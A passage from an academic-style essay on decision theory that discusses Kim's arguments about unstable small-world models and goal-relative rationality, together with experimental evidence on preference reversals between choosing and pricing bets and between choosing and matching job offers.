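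Kim also says that if beliefs and desires are stable, preferences must be too, but his two equations do not guarantee this. Suppose the investment is in a company that runs Himalayan expeditions. The investment always works in good weather and works one time in five in bad weather, so its overall chance of working is still 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose also that Everest is worth 10 in good weather, when Carl would reach the summit, and 2 in bad weather, when he would not. Its average value is then 6. If Carl used 0.6 and 6 in his simple model, both equations would hold. Investing would be worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 in that model, so he would choose the Maldives. But he can go to Everest only if the investment works, and in that case the weather is probably good. In the detailed model, investing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.2, so he would invest. To rule out such cases, the definition needs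 something like Savage's condition that the value of a prize must not depend on which small-world event occurs. The rest of this section takes strong stability to include stable preferences.

### Why new questions change old judgments

Kim describes three ways added detail can change an agent's mind, and thinks they apply to any model simple enough to grasp.

The agent may have overlooked a correlation. Suppose Carl asks whether the stock market will rise. He thinks the investment has a 0.8 chance of working if the market rises and a 0.4 chance if it doesn't, and he gives a rise a probability of only 0.2. The investment's overall chance is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, when he had previously put it at 0.6. With Everest valued at 10, the expected value of investing falls from 6 to 4.8, which is below the value of the Maldives.

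New questions can also bring to mind values the agent had not been using. Carl may first judge the Everest trip by his wish to go, and remember how much he hates failing only when he pictures himself turning back below the summit. Kim suggests this happens partly because refinement changes how people look at an outcome. In the simple model, Carl treats going to Everest as if it were valuable in itself, whereas in the detailed model it is an act he values for what it may lead to.

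Even if Carl's values stay the same, he may start to trade them off differently. Suppose he cares only about adventure and success, and scores each outcome out of ten on both. Reaching the summit scores 10 on both, while missing it scores 10 for adventure and 0 for success. If adventure gets four fifths of the weight, missing the summit is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If the thought of failure leads him to give success four fifths of the weight instead, missing the summit is worth 2. The Maldives scores 5 on both and staying at home scores 0 on both, so their utilities don't change. These are the utilities in the two versions of the detailed model in the table, so the change in weights is enough to reverse his choice.

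Even after adding these questions to the model, Carl could go on to ask whether he might need the invested money for an emergency, or how frostbite would affect the rest of his life. Kim concludes that if every belief and desire may count, the only stable model is the complete one, or at least one too large for a human being to grasp. The piecemeal strategy would then fail, because an agent could not work out her attitudes to complete descriptions from her attitudes to simple ones.

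### A plausible claim without a proof

Kim says that his argument will "mimic a mathematical proof by induction". He takes an arbitrary graspable model, argues that it leaves out something that would change the agent's judgments, and applies the same reasoning to the larger model that includes it. The agent can recognize that the smaller model is unstable without grasping the larger one, as long as she can see that some missing fact is related in the right way to what is already there. A proof would have to show that every graspable model leaves out such a fact, but Kim says only that the sources of instability "seem completely general" and that there "appear to be enough" relevant possibilities.

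The argument about correlations has the clearest gap. A correlation doesn't change a probability that already takes it into account. If Carl thinks the market is equally likely to rise or not, the investment's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, as before. Kim suggests that Carl will become more confident in the investment if a rising market is more likely than not and is positively correlated with success, but he could become less confident. If the chance of a rise is 0.6, and the chance of success is 0.7 if the market rises and 0.3 if it doesn't, the overall chance of success is 0.54, down from 0.6.

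Coherence requires the probability that the investment works to equal the probability that the market rises and the investment works plus the probability that the market doesn't rise and the investment works. If the numbers don't match, Carl can change either the total or the parts. Kim acknowledges this in a footnote and replies that always keeping the total would treat the market as irrelevant. That is a good objection to a rule of never changing the total, but it doesn't show that Carl's original total of 0.6 was mistaken. He may have based it on long experience of similar investments in all kinds of markets.

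There also seem to be exceptions. Kim gives the example of someone betting on a coin flip, who need not consider the coin's color. In his later article, he says that few possibilities seem relevant to whether to open a door with the left hand or the right. One could invent a story in which the choice of hand mattered, but a person with no reason to believe it has no reason to change her mind.

The expected utilities in Carl's model may keep changing forever without changing what he should do. Suppose investing has an expected utility of 5.4 and the Maldives 5, as in the last row of the table. The next question lowers the expected utility of investing by 0.15, and each later question lowers it by at most half as much as the one before. The total fall never exceeds 0.3, so investing always stays ahead. The changes might not shrink in this way, though, because Carl might think of the most serious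 danger last.

So Kim has made his claim plausible without proving it, and it is more plausible for strong stability than for weak. Strong stability requires that no further thought could change Carl's utility for Everest even slightly, and few models of important decisions could meet that requirement. A careful model could more plausibly settle which of two acts is better, particularly when one is much better. The dissertation's argument depends on the premise that rationality requires strong stability, and a Comprehensive Bayesian who wanted only a reliable ranking of the available acts could reject that premise. But rejecting it would not rescue the whole piecemeal strategy, which was supposed to provide coherent preferences for every decision problem, including those in which the options are nearly tied.

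### Everything relevant, and nothing else

In the later article, Kim considers a demand that seems much more reasonable than requiring a view on everything. A person choosing between chicken and fish doesn't need to think about donkeys in blue hats, but she may need to think about how clean the restaurant is. On this proposal, a possibility is relevant if considering it could affect which preferences are reasonable for her, given her beliefs and desires. *All-things-relevant rationality* requires her to have, in each decision problem, a coherent set of preferences determined by her beliefs and desires about all the relevant states and consequences.

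This requirement doesn't apply across decision problems, so accepting it already means giving up the idea that coherence must extend to a person's background attitudes. The man with the two menus could satisfy it in both problems if the relevant considerations differed. But it is still very demanding within a single problem. If a deliberator has included everything that could change her judgments, her model must be stable, meaning that adding any other possibility would leave those judgments unchanged. If no model she can grasp is stable, she can't meet the requirement, for much the same reason that she couldn't consider everything.

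Kim gives two examples, a move in chess and a free weekend. The chess player may have to consider a great many ways the game could go. But this example doesn't fit his argument well, because chess is hard only in the amount of calculation it takes, as his own dissertation points out, and no new question will change what counts as winning.

The weekend is a better example. Someone planning hers might start with her immediate family, then notice that her plans also affect her work and her health, and then think of the people she would or wouldn't meet. Those effects have effects of their own. Kim compares this to W. V. Quine's argument that almost any observation can bear on a scientific hypothesis, given suitable other beliefs. Similarly, almost any consequence can bear on an act, given suitable states of the world.

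The comparison shows that almost anything could be relevant to somebody, but not that almost everything is relevant to her. If she goes to the shops on Saturday, she may delay a stranger by ten seconds and so change the course of that stranger's life. But if she has no more reason to expect a good change than a bad one, taking it into account won't alter her preferences, so the effect is irrelevant by Kim's own definition. Many remote effects are probably like this, but she can't tell which ones are without thinking about them. She may have good reason to believe that what she has left out would make no difference, but she will seldom know it.

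According to the philosopher Bengt Hansson, whom Kim quotes, a usable theory must let a gambler decide how to play one game without deciding all future games, and let a businessman bid for a job without a complete strategy for the firm. Hansson says the future must be divisible into "the current problem" and "the rest". All-things-relevant rationality doesn't permit a clean division, because anything in "the rest" that would change the person's mind becomes part of the current problem. Kim's solution is to let the person limit which of her concerns count in a particular deliberation.

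### Other ways to deal with instability

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore agrees with Kim that people can't take account of everything relevant, but he concludes that Bayesian decision theory applies only in small worlds. He compares it to Euclidean geometry. The angles of a small triangle drawn on the ground add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but those of a very large one add up to noticeably more, because the earth is round. He thinks economists who use Savage's theory everywhere are like people who insist that the earth is flat.

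Binmore bases the restriction on the work a person must do before the axioms can apply. When Savage learned that his answers to Allais's lottery questions were inconsistent, he revised them. Binmore thinks a person must do the same with all her judgments. She asks what she would believe after each thing she might learn, and "massages" her first impressions until they are consistent. She can finish only if she can foresee everything she might learn. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) similarly describes a small world as one in which the structure of the situation is fully known.

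Binmore thinks that changing your mind can be perfectly rational in a large world. Suppose Alice considers one event more likely than another. Then something happens whose implications she had never worked out, and she reverses her view after thinking about it. This would be irrational if she had already examined every possibility, but otherwise she would be foolish not to think again. On this view, Carl does nothing wrong when he changes his mind about Everest, though he would be mistaken to treat his first table as a small world.

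This is a sensible account of surprises, but it means the theory applies to few decisions. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, and he accepts Bayesian statistics when similar starting probabilities have worked well in similar cases. Carl's decision is unlikely to qualify, and so are most decisions about careers, marriages and holidays. The comparison with geometry also raises the question of how to tell when a small model is good enough, which Binmore's restriction doesn't answer. Surveyors can tell when flat geometry is good enough because they know how the error grows with the size of the triangle, but nobody has a similar formula for the error caused by what a decision model leaves out.

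*Making decisions in large worlds* explains that Savage developed a quite different set of ideas for large worlds in the second half of his book, and that those who know of this attempt usually consider it a failure. More recently, researchers on learning have tried to keep a person's categories open to revision, so that she can add possibilities she had not thought of. Such methods could help Carl change his model sensibly, but they would not make his first model stable.

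Another approach is to work with several small worlds at once, and the decision analyst Simon French has proposed axioms for "parallel small worlds". Making each world coherent would not be enough to deal with instability, since Carl's two models are each coherent and can still disagree. The models also have to be connected, for example by a common measure. In the simple model, Carl values the Maldives as much as a wheel with a 0.5 chance of Everest. In the detailed model where missing the summit is worth 2, the wheel would need a chance of about 0.83 to match the Maldives. By comparing these numbers, Carl could discover that his models conflict and roughly by how much. He would still have to decide which one to trust. Here he has more reason to trust the detailed one, because it includes everything in the simple one and a question whose answer he cares about.

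In *Savage Revisited*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (1986) argues that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. Kim cites him for the result that a person's preferences can stay fixed while the probabilities that represent them change with the description of the problem. Jones is an example. If his probability of a sunny summer were simply a fact that his choices revealed, it would be odd for it to depend on whether "owning the convertible" counts as an outcome or a gamble.

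Shafer sees an expected utility analysis as an argument that compares someone's decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison can be good or bad. In a casino, a prize of $100 is worth the same wherever the ball lands. Jones's convertible is worth three times as much in a sunny summer as in a wet one, so the comparison is poor if his ticket depends on the weather and much better if it depends on the spin of a wheel. On this view, instability is a reason to trust a particular analysis less, and perhaps to look for a better argument, but it doesn't show that Jones is irrational. Shafer also thinks that Savage's case for the axioms "relies heavily on assumptions that have been empirically refuted", so evidence about how people form preferences is relevant to that case, even if the axioms are meant only as a standard.

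## Evidence that preferences depend on the task

Shafer summed up three decades of research on choice by saying that the preferences people express "depend on the questions asked". Much of the evidence comes from asking people about the same two options in different ways. If their beliefs and desires settle which option they prefer, the form of the question shouldn't matter. For example, someone who would choose one gamble over another should also put a higher price on the gamble they would choose. A *preference reversal* occurs when a person's preference between two options changes because the question is asked differently.

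### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suspected that people attend mainly to the chances when they choose between gambles, and mainly to the money when they price them. They tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) with pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. Each pair had a "safer bet", which gave a good chance of a modest win, and a "long shot", which gave a smaller chance of a larger win. In one pair, the safer bet had a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average. The long shot had a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2, worth $3.94.

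In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet they would rather play from pairs that each held a safer bet and a long shot. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the two kinds of bet about equally often. But when they had chosen the safer bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time, and 127 students did so every time. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and these ratings were as high when their prices reversed their choice as when they didn't, so the reversals were not just a sign of indifference.

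The second experiment used buying prices, the most a person would pay to play, and produced fewer reversals than selling prices had. Yet utility theory allows some reversals with buying prices and none with selling prices, because paying for a ticket changes what the buyer can end up with. For example, someone who pays $3 and wins $4 is only $1 better off.

In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They saw each pair three times, and before the final choice the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. For the selling prices, the wheel generated a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount of the offer; otherwise, the student played the bet. This rule gives students a reason to state their true price, because a student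 who thinks a bet is worth 385 points but asks for 550 will miss out on an offer of 450. Eleven of the 14 students still reversed at least once in the predicted direction.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where people gambled with their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). The 44 participants completed 53 games, each lasting one to four hours. Seven were casino dealers, and the others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. Most played for 5 or 10 cents a chip, though one lost $82.75.

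| Experiment | Prices | After choosing the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | After choosing the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Selling, real money | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favorable bets | Selling, real money | 81% | 10% |

The casino players also faced bets that would lose them money on average, each a mirror image of a favorable one. In these pairs, the long shot carried a small chance of a large loss. In 76% of the cases where players chose the long shot over the other bet, they later offered to pay more to get rid of it than to get rid of the other bet. This helps to rule out two explanations of the main result, that people ask for high prices out of a habit of bargaining or because they want to keep the bets and play them, since either motive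 would have made reversals with losing bets less common. The evidence from these bets is weaker, however, because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out about a third of the responses. In most of those, the player had treated one bet in the pair as worth having and the other as worth paying to avoid.

They argue that the reversals occur because a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward. The $4 prize of the safer bet needs hardly any adjustment. The $16 prize of the long shot should come down by about three quarters, but people don't lower it enough. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets' expected values, while prices for safer bets averaged 7 cents less. One student defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, though his chance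 of winning was only 7 in 36.

A choice has no such starting point, because the person can compare the two bets feature by feature. The second experiment supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the other prize, the more people priced the long shot above the other bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had almost no relation to their choices (−0.03). Differences in how much each bet could lose strongly affected people's choices but hardly affected their prices.

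### Could it be carelessness?

A few careless answers would produce some reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which such mistakes produce all of them. In the model, each person has a true preference, which favors the safer bet with probability *p* in both tasks. People sometimes give the opposite of their true preference, at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing.

Let *a* be the share of responses in which people both choose the safer bet and price it higher, and *d* the share in which they do both for the long shot. Let *b* be the share in which they choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher, and *c* the share with the opposite reversal. The model then implies

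$$p(1-p)=\frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

In the first experiment the four shares were *a* = 0.085, *b* = 0.425, *c* = 0.031 and *d* = 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one half. The other two experiments also gave values above 0.25, so no value of *p* fits any of the three. The predicted kind of reversal was also about fourteen times as common as the other in the first experiment, whereas the model would make the two equally common if *p* were one half.

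This is strong evidence against explaining the results by mistakes that are equally likely in both directions. Other explanations based on error remain possible, since people might make larger mistakes about long shots than about safer bets. But those errors would depend on both the task and the kind of bet, which is much closer to what Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed.

### Choosing a job and matching it

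Preferences can also reverse when no gambling is involved. Kim's main example comes from *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (Fischer et al., 1999). College students compared job offers that differed only in salary and vacation. In the *choice* task, they picked between jobs A and B. Later, in the *matching* task, they saw job A beside job C and filled in the salary that would make the two equally attractive.

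| | Salary | Vacation |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | $31,500 | 15 days |
| Job B | $36,500 | 5 days |
| Job C | The student fills this in | 5 days |

Job B does not appear in the matching task, but a student's answer still implies a preference between A and B. A student who writes $40,000 is indifferent between A and C. Job C has the same vacation as B and pays $3,500 more, so she should prefer C to B, and therefore A to B. If she writes less than $36,500, the same reasoning shows that she prefers B to A, and if she writes exactly $36,500, she is indifferent between A and B.

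Her answers also imply how much she values a day off. By choosing B over A, she gives up ten days for $5,000, so on average a day is worth less than $500 to her. By writing $40,000, she asks for $8,500 to give up the same ten days, or $850 a day.

According to Kim, 75% of the students favored the higher salary when they chose, but only 25% did when they matched. So at least half of them must have picked the higher salary in the choice task but given a matching answer that didn't favor it.

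The inference from matching assumes that nobody prefers a lower salary with the same vacation. Kim cites an experiment that tested an assumption of this kind. In *Testing explanations of preference reversal*, Cubitt, Munro and Starmer (2004) found that too few people chose an option that was worse in every respect for such choices to explain reversals. The inference also assumes that preferences are transitive. A student with circular preferences could prefer B to A, be indifferent between A and C, and still prefer C to B.

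Before comparing the tasks, researchers ask people which of the two features matters more. In this study it was salary. Other experiments have also found that people give the more important feature more weight when they choose than when they match. Psychologists call this the *prominence effect*, and Kim credits a 1988 paper by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that it extends to other tasks. People's answers resembled choices when they said how strongly they preferred an option, and matching when they gave an option a monetary value. Ratings fell in between. That paper attributes the effect to the difference between qualitative tasks, such as picking an option, and quantitative ones, such as filling in a number.

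Fischer and colleagues propose a different explanation, the *task-goal hypothesis*. Someone choosing between options needs to find a difference between them, and the most important feature is an obvious place to look. Someone matching options is trying to make them equal, so she must work out how much of one feature makes up for a loss of the other. The prominent feature should therefore get more weight whenever the goal of a task is to tell options apart. Fischer and colleagues report strong support from three studies, which also covered methods that professional decision analysts use to measure preferences. An analyst who recommends a policy based on matching answers may recommend something that the same people would vote against.

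### Cycles, incentives and practice

Economists had reason to look for another explanation, since most of their models assume that preferences stay the same across tasks. David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' results as applied to economics, but the reversals persisted.

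Others suspected that the experiments' incentives caused the reversals. The rule with random offers is sure to reward honest pricing only if people satisfy axioms such as independence, and choices between Allais's lotteries show that many people don't. A person with stable preferences might therefore name a misleading price. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* mentions explanations of this kind by Charles Holt and by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, and reports that later experiments contradicted them.

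Another possibility is that people's preferences are stable but intransitive. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student three times chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. His final selling prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the long shot. Suppose he had also been offered a choice between each bet and a sure 450 points. If he took the long shot over the 450 points, and the 450 points over the safer bet, his preferences would form a cycle, since he also preferred the safer bet to the long shot. If he took the 450 points over the long shot, his choices could be transitive, but his price of 550 would be more than the long shot was worth to him when he chose.

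Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that mispricing is the main cause, especially the overpricing of long shots, and that intransitive preferences can't adequately explain the effect. They also found reversals between payments at different times. Li and Loomes (2022) retested these and found reversals at similar levels, even after adjusting for the considerable variability in people's answers. But they disagreed with Tversky and colleagues about the cause, because people overvalued both options compared with what their choices implied, and their choices were also intransitive to a substantial degree. So overpricing is probably only part of the explanation, at least for payments over time.

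A preference is *context-free* if it depends only on the options and not on how someone asks about them. Preferences can be context-free even if they run in a circle, so ruling out context-free preferences is a much stronger result than ruling out expected utility. Cubitt and colleagues designed their experiment to test economic explanations with better controls than earlier studies had, and to test psychological explanations as well. The reversals they found were inconsistent with all the best-known economic explanations, and with context-free preferences of any kind. Kim takes this to distinguish reversals from many other human biases, which count as irrational only relative to some theory of what rational people would do. If Cubitt and colleagues are right, a theory of rational preference could describe these people's answers only if it let their preferences depend on the task.

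However, Cubitt and colleagues also found that several psychological theories of reversals didn't fit their data, and Kim cites their paper for criticisms of the task-goal hypothesis. So it is much clearer that the task affects people's preferences than how it does. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by combining an effect of the task with randomness in people's choices. They point out that an experimenter can reduce reversals just by making the pricing task match choosing more closely, without making anybody more rational "at any deeper level".

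This also makes it harder to argue that people have stable preferences and need practice to discover them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) found that repeated trading reduced the gap between buying and selling prices but did not reduce preference reversals. Even if reversals did fade with practice in other experiments, people might only have learned to answer the two questions in the same way.

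Researchers have replicated the basic effect many times over half a century, so there is little doubt that it is real. Its size varies a good deal with the procedure. In the original experiments, for example, it differed between buying and selling prices. The bets in those experiments were also closely matched in expected value, which makes reversals easier to produce. Nobody would expect a person to choose $5 over $10, however the experimenter put the question. The results therefore show that people's preferences often depend on the task when the options are hard to compare, but many other preferences may not.

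### From the experiments to a norm

A pattern of preferences may be irrational even if it is common. Lichtenstein and Slovic left open whether the pattern they found was irrational. They thought that deciding this would require comparing the harm from people's errors with the effort of avoiding them, and they noted that the world, unlike their experiments, isn't designed to exploit people's shortcuts.

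They also tried to persuade the eleven students who had reversed in the third experiment to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the interviewer showed how they could keep losing points through a series of trades. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. Most of the students therefore reacted much as Savage did to his own inconsistent answers. One student was not bothered by the inconsistency and said that he used "two different models" for choosing and pricing, both sound enough for betting.

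Kim uses reversals to argue against COMPLETE, the thesis that coherence is the whole of instrumental rationality. He thinks it looked plausible because theorists assumed that people come to a decision with a rich set of beliefs and desires and only have to make them coherent. But if someone hasn't yet made the judgments she needs, or if her judgments depend on how she approaches the problem, telling her that they should be coherent isn't very informative without telling her how to form them.

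*Values and preferences* distinguishes two senses in which preferences may be "constructed", and Kim's argument draws on both. A person may calculate the preference during the decision, or the preference may be sensitive to context. Maya, who cares only about rent and the walk to work, has to calculate which flat she prefers, but she would get the same answer however anyone asked. Calculation alone is therefore little threat to COMPLETE. The threat comes from context-sensitivity, and preference reversals are good evidence that preferences are context-sensitive.

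Even so, a follower of Hume could accept the evidence and keep COMPLETE. On this view, how people arrive at their preferences is a matter for psychology, and any coherent result is as rational as any other. Kim therefore needs to show that people can form coherent preferences in better and worse ways. In the job offers, a student who values ten days off at less than $5,000 when choosing and at $8,500 when matching has learned nothing new about the jobs. Only the question has changed, and that is no reason to value vacation differently. Each answer may be coherent on its own, but something seems to have gone wrong. This supports Kim's case against COMPLETE, but it also makes the student's reversal look like a mistake. Kim doesn't claim that the goal of a laboratory task justifies a preference, and he looks for a justification in people's ordinary goals.

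The experiments bear less directly on EXTENDED. They count against the assumption usually used to support it, that deliberative judgments simply express background attitudes, but EXTENDED could be true even if that assumption is false. Kim also considers Global Coherence as a support for EXTENDED, and his objection to it doesn't rest on these experiments.

One could also resist Kim's reading of the experiments. In their casino report, Lichtenstein and Slovic say that people may be forced into strategies that "do an injustice" to their "underlying system of values", which suggests that people do have stable values but that some tasks make them hard to express. This is plausible for the long shots if overpricing is the main problem, because choices could then express what people want while prices distort it. It is harder to apply to the jobs, because the students may have neglected vacation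 when they chose or given salary too little weight when they matched, and the data don't show which answer was closer to what they wanted.

The worry that people could escape incoherence by dividing up their decision problems also applies here. The student's preferences violate even Deliberative Coherence if choosing and matching belong to one problem, but not if they are separate problems. In the third gambling experiment, students chose and priced the same bets in one session and played none of them for money until they had given all their answers, so it is natural to see the whole session as one problem. Kim could treat the choices and the prices as separate deliberations, but he would need a reason beyond the fact that the experimenter asked two questions.

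## Building preferences from a goal

A person who judges two decision problems by different standards needs something to justify the difference. In his dissertation, Kim justifies it by the different goals she has adopted. He takes the idea from the task-goal hypothesis, but he has everyday goals in mind. For example, someone who wants to get to a meeting on time has a reason to attend to some results of her choice and ignore others.

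Kim builds the norm of *Local Coherence* on this idea. In each decision problem, an agent's preferences need only take account of her beliefs and desires about the states and consequences she has marked as relevant. All-things-relevant rationality also restricted her to what was relevant, but there a possibility could be relevant by bearing on anything she cared about. Under Local Coherence, she first decides which of her concerns count in this deliberation, and a possibility is relevant only if it bears on those. Someone who has decided to judge lunch by its price can leave the queue out of her model, even if she normally hates waiting.

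Kim calls the resulting standard "all-else-neglected rationality". It is *deliberation-specific* because it requires coherence only within one decision problem and only about what the agent has marked as relevant. He writes "rational*" with an asterisk because the standard is minimal, and a person can meet it even with a badly chosen goal.

### From values to desires

The construction starts with values, which Kim understands as desires for properties. To value punctuality is to prefer being on time to being late when the two outcomes are otherwise the same. A value can also cover a range of properties. Someone who values running a marathon quickly prefers the faster of any two finishing times, all else being equal. Kim thinks values like these are fairly stable. Most people value wealth, leisure and health whatever they are deciding, so he counts values among their background attitudes.

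A value seldom settles a choice by itself, because all else is seldom equal. Suppose a taxi would get someone to her meeting on time for $40, while the subway costs $3 and would make her late. The outcomes differ in money as well as punctuality, so valuing punctuality doesn't determine which she should prefer. If she adopts the goal of simply being on time, the only relevant consequences are being on time and being late. She can then apply the preference for punctuality that she held when all else was equal, because she neglects the money and every other difference, such as whether she arrives sweaty.

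Building preferences from a goal can change which act is best. Kim mentions a gambler who decides to win at least $300 or go home with nothing. Suppose one bet gives her a 0.5 chance of winning $300 and another gives her a 0.9 chance of winning $250. The second bet has higher average winnings, $225 against $150. But relative to her goal, $250 is no better than nothing. If reaching the goal has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0, the bets have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0, so she should take the first.

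Many goals involve several values, and the agent also needs to know how they trade off. An official who wants the best health program for a city might care about its health benefits, cost and political viability. These values don't determine whether an expensive program that works well is better than a cheap one that works less well. Kim thinks the goal has to settle this. When the official says what she means by "the best program", she includes how much cost she would accept for a given improvement in health.

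Kim therefore defines a goal as a *partial function* from values to deliberative desires. Unlike an ordinary function, a partial function may have no output for some inputs. Here the input is a set of values and the output is the desires that the agent should use in the deliberation. A runner's goal might turn her values for success and health into a ranking of the ways her race could end, but have no output for wealth and leisure, which she isn't considering. Two goals can also turn the same values into different desires, so we can't work out a person's goal just from her values.

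*Goal-relative rationality* is the version of Kim's minimal standard that uses goals in this way. An agent is rational* in a decision problem exactly when her preferences in that problem are coherent and permissible given her goal.

### Finishing a marathon

Kim's main example is a runner who hasn't trained properly and is worried about her health. She decides to do everything she can to finish the marathon, so long as she suffers no lasting physical damage. This goal picks out two values, success and health. She may finish or not, and she may end up healthy, in temporary pain or with permanent damage, so there are six possible outcomes.

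Six outcomes make 15 pairs. In nine of them, the outcomes differ only in success or only in health, so her values settle the preference directly. Transitivity settles three more. For example, she prefers finishing healthy to finishing in temporary pain, and finishing in temporary pain to not finishing in temporary pain, so she must prefer finishing healthy to not finishing in temporary pain. Three pairs remain open:

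- finishing in temporary pain, or not finishing but staying healthy
- finishing with permanent damage, or not finishing but staying healthy
- finishing with permanent damage, or not finishing and having temporary pain

In each of these pairs, one outcome is better for success and the other for health. Five complete rankings of the six outcomes agree with her values. They all rank finishing healthy as best and not finishing, with permanent damage, as worst. Her values don't determine the second-worst outcome, although Kim says they do. Three of the rankings put not finishing, with temporary pain, second-worst, and the other two put finishing with permanent damage there.

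Her goal closes the gaps. Success matters more to her than health as long as there is no lasting damage, so she should prefer finishing in temporary pain to not finishing and staying healthy. Once lasting damage is involved, health matters more, so she should prefer either way of not finishing without damage to finishing with it. Only one of the five rankings fits:

| | Healthy | Temporary pain | Permanent damage |
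|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1st | 2nd | 5th |
| Don't finish | 3rd | 4th | 6th |

If her goal were to finish no matter what, finishing with permanent damage would move up to third. Kim says it would then be irrational for her to want to avoid the mildest pain more than she wanted to finish. On the orthodox account, there would be nothing wrong with this desire, since it can be part of a coherent set of desires. A goal therefore further narrows the range of utility functions that may represent the agent's desires.

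It may not narrow the range enough to settle what she should do. Suppose the runner is already in pain after 20 miles. If she stops, the pain will be temporary. If she goes on, she will certainly finish, but with a 0.1 chance of permanent damage. Let finishing with temporary pain be worth 8 to her and stopping with temporary pain be worth 4. If finishing with permanent damage is worth 0, going on has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, which is more than 4, so she should go on. If finishing with permanent damage is worth −50, going on has an expected utility of only 2.2, so she should stop. Both sets of numbers agree with the ranking in the table.

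Kim assumes for simplicity that a goal determines a complete ranking of the consequences, though he says he could relax this assumption. But a ranking is not enough for risky choices. Unless the runner's goal also determines how much risk of damage she would accept to finish, either choice is permissible. Perhaps she meant that she would accept no risk, but then no ordinary utility function can represent her goal. Even if damage has a utility of −50, she should go on when the chance of damage is only 0.05, since the expected utility of going on is then 5.1. A lower utility would reduce the risk she should accept but not eliminate it.

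It is also unclear what may count as a goal. Kim allows any attitude or judgment that can pick out the relevant values and determine preferences over the relevant consequences. A critic could object that for each of the five rankings of the runner's outcomes, we can think of a goal that would produce it. If we worked out her goal from her preferences, they would always fit it, and goal-relative rationality would require nothing beyond ordinary coherence.

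The requirement has content only if we can identify the goal in some other way, for example from what she resolved before the race. If she resolved to finish no matter what and then comes to care more about a slight ache, we can criticize her even if her new desires cohere with one another. Kim says he keeps the general Humean idea that instrumental rationality is just coherence, but he adds the agent's judgments about her goals to the attitudes that have to cohere.

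### Choosing plans by their goals

Once Kim's agent has a utility function that suits her goal, she maximizes expected utility in the usual way. Krantz and Kunreuther (2007), in *Goals and plans in decision making*, move further from standard decision theory. They reject the view, which they trace to Plato, that all goals contribute to a single quantity such as happiness or utility. They prefer a suggestion they find in Aristotle, that how goals fit together should vary with the occasion.

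A standard decision table has a column for each state. Krantz and Kunreuther use a column for each goal, and each cell shows how likely a plan is to achieve that goal. In their main example, a homeowner is deciding whether to buy flood insurance for a year in which there is a 15% chance of a flood and a 2% chance of a catastrophic one. They list eight goals, of which three are enough to show how the method works:

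| Plan | Feel that the decision was justified | Avoid constant anxiety about floods | Avoid a catastrophic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Don't buy | 0.85 | 0 | 0.98 |

The homeowner will feel justified in buying insurance only if there is a flood, and in not buying it only if there isn't. One way to evaluate a plan is to multiply each entry by the value of its goal and add up the results. If the three goals are worth 4, 4 and 10, buying scores 0.6 + 4 + 10 = 14.6, and not buying scores 3.4 + 0 + 9.8 = 13.2.

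People often buy flood insurance after a flood and cancel it after several dry years. Krantz and Kunreuther suggest that their anxiety has faded, so they value avoiding it less. If the value of avoiding anxiety falls from 4 to 1, buying scores 11.6 and not buying still scores 13.2, so the homeowner cancels even though the chance of a flood hasn't changed. Someone who cared much more about avoiding a catastrophe, valuing it at 200 for example, would keep the policy because buying would still score higher, at 201.6 to 199.4.

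Krantz and Kunreuther, like Kim, think that the goals a person considers, and the importance of each, can depend on the context. But they let people combine goals in different ways. Someone might rule out any plan that isn't likely enough to achieve an important goal, or compare two plans by counting how many goals each achieves better than the other.

Counting the features on which one option beats another can lead to a cycle of preferences. Suppose a customer is comparing three insurance policies. Policy A has the best cover for catastrophes but the highest price. Policy B has the lowest price but the highest deductible, which is the part of a loss she has to pay herself. Policy C has the lowest deductible but the worst cover. Each policy comes second on the remaining feature. A then beats B on cover and deductible, B beats C on cover and price, and C beats A on deductible and price. The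 customer therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although her goals have not changed.

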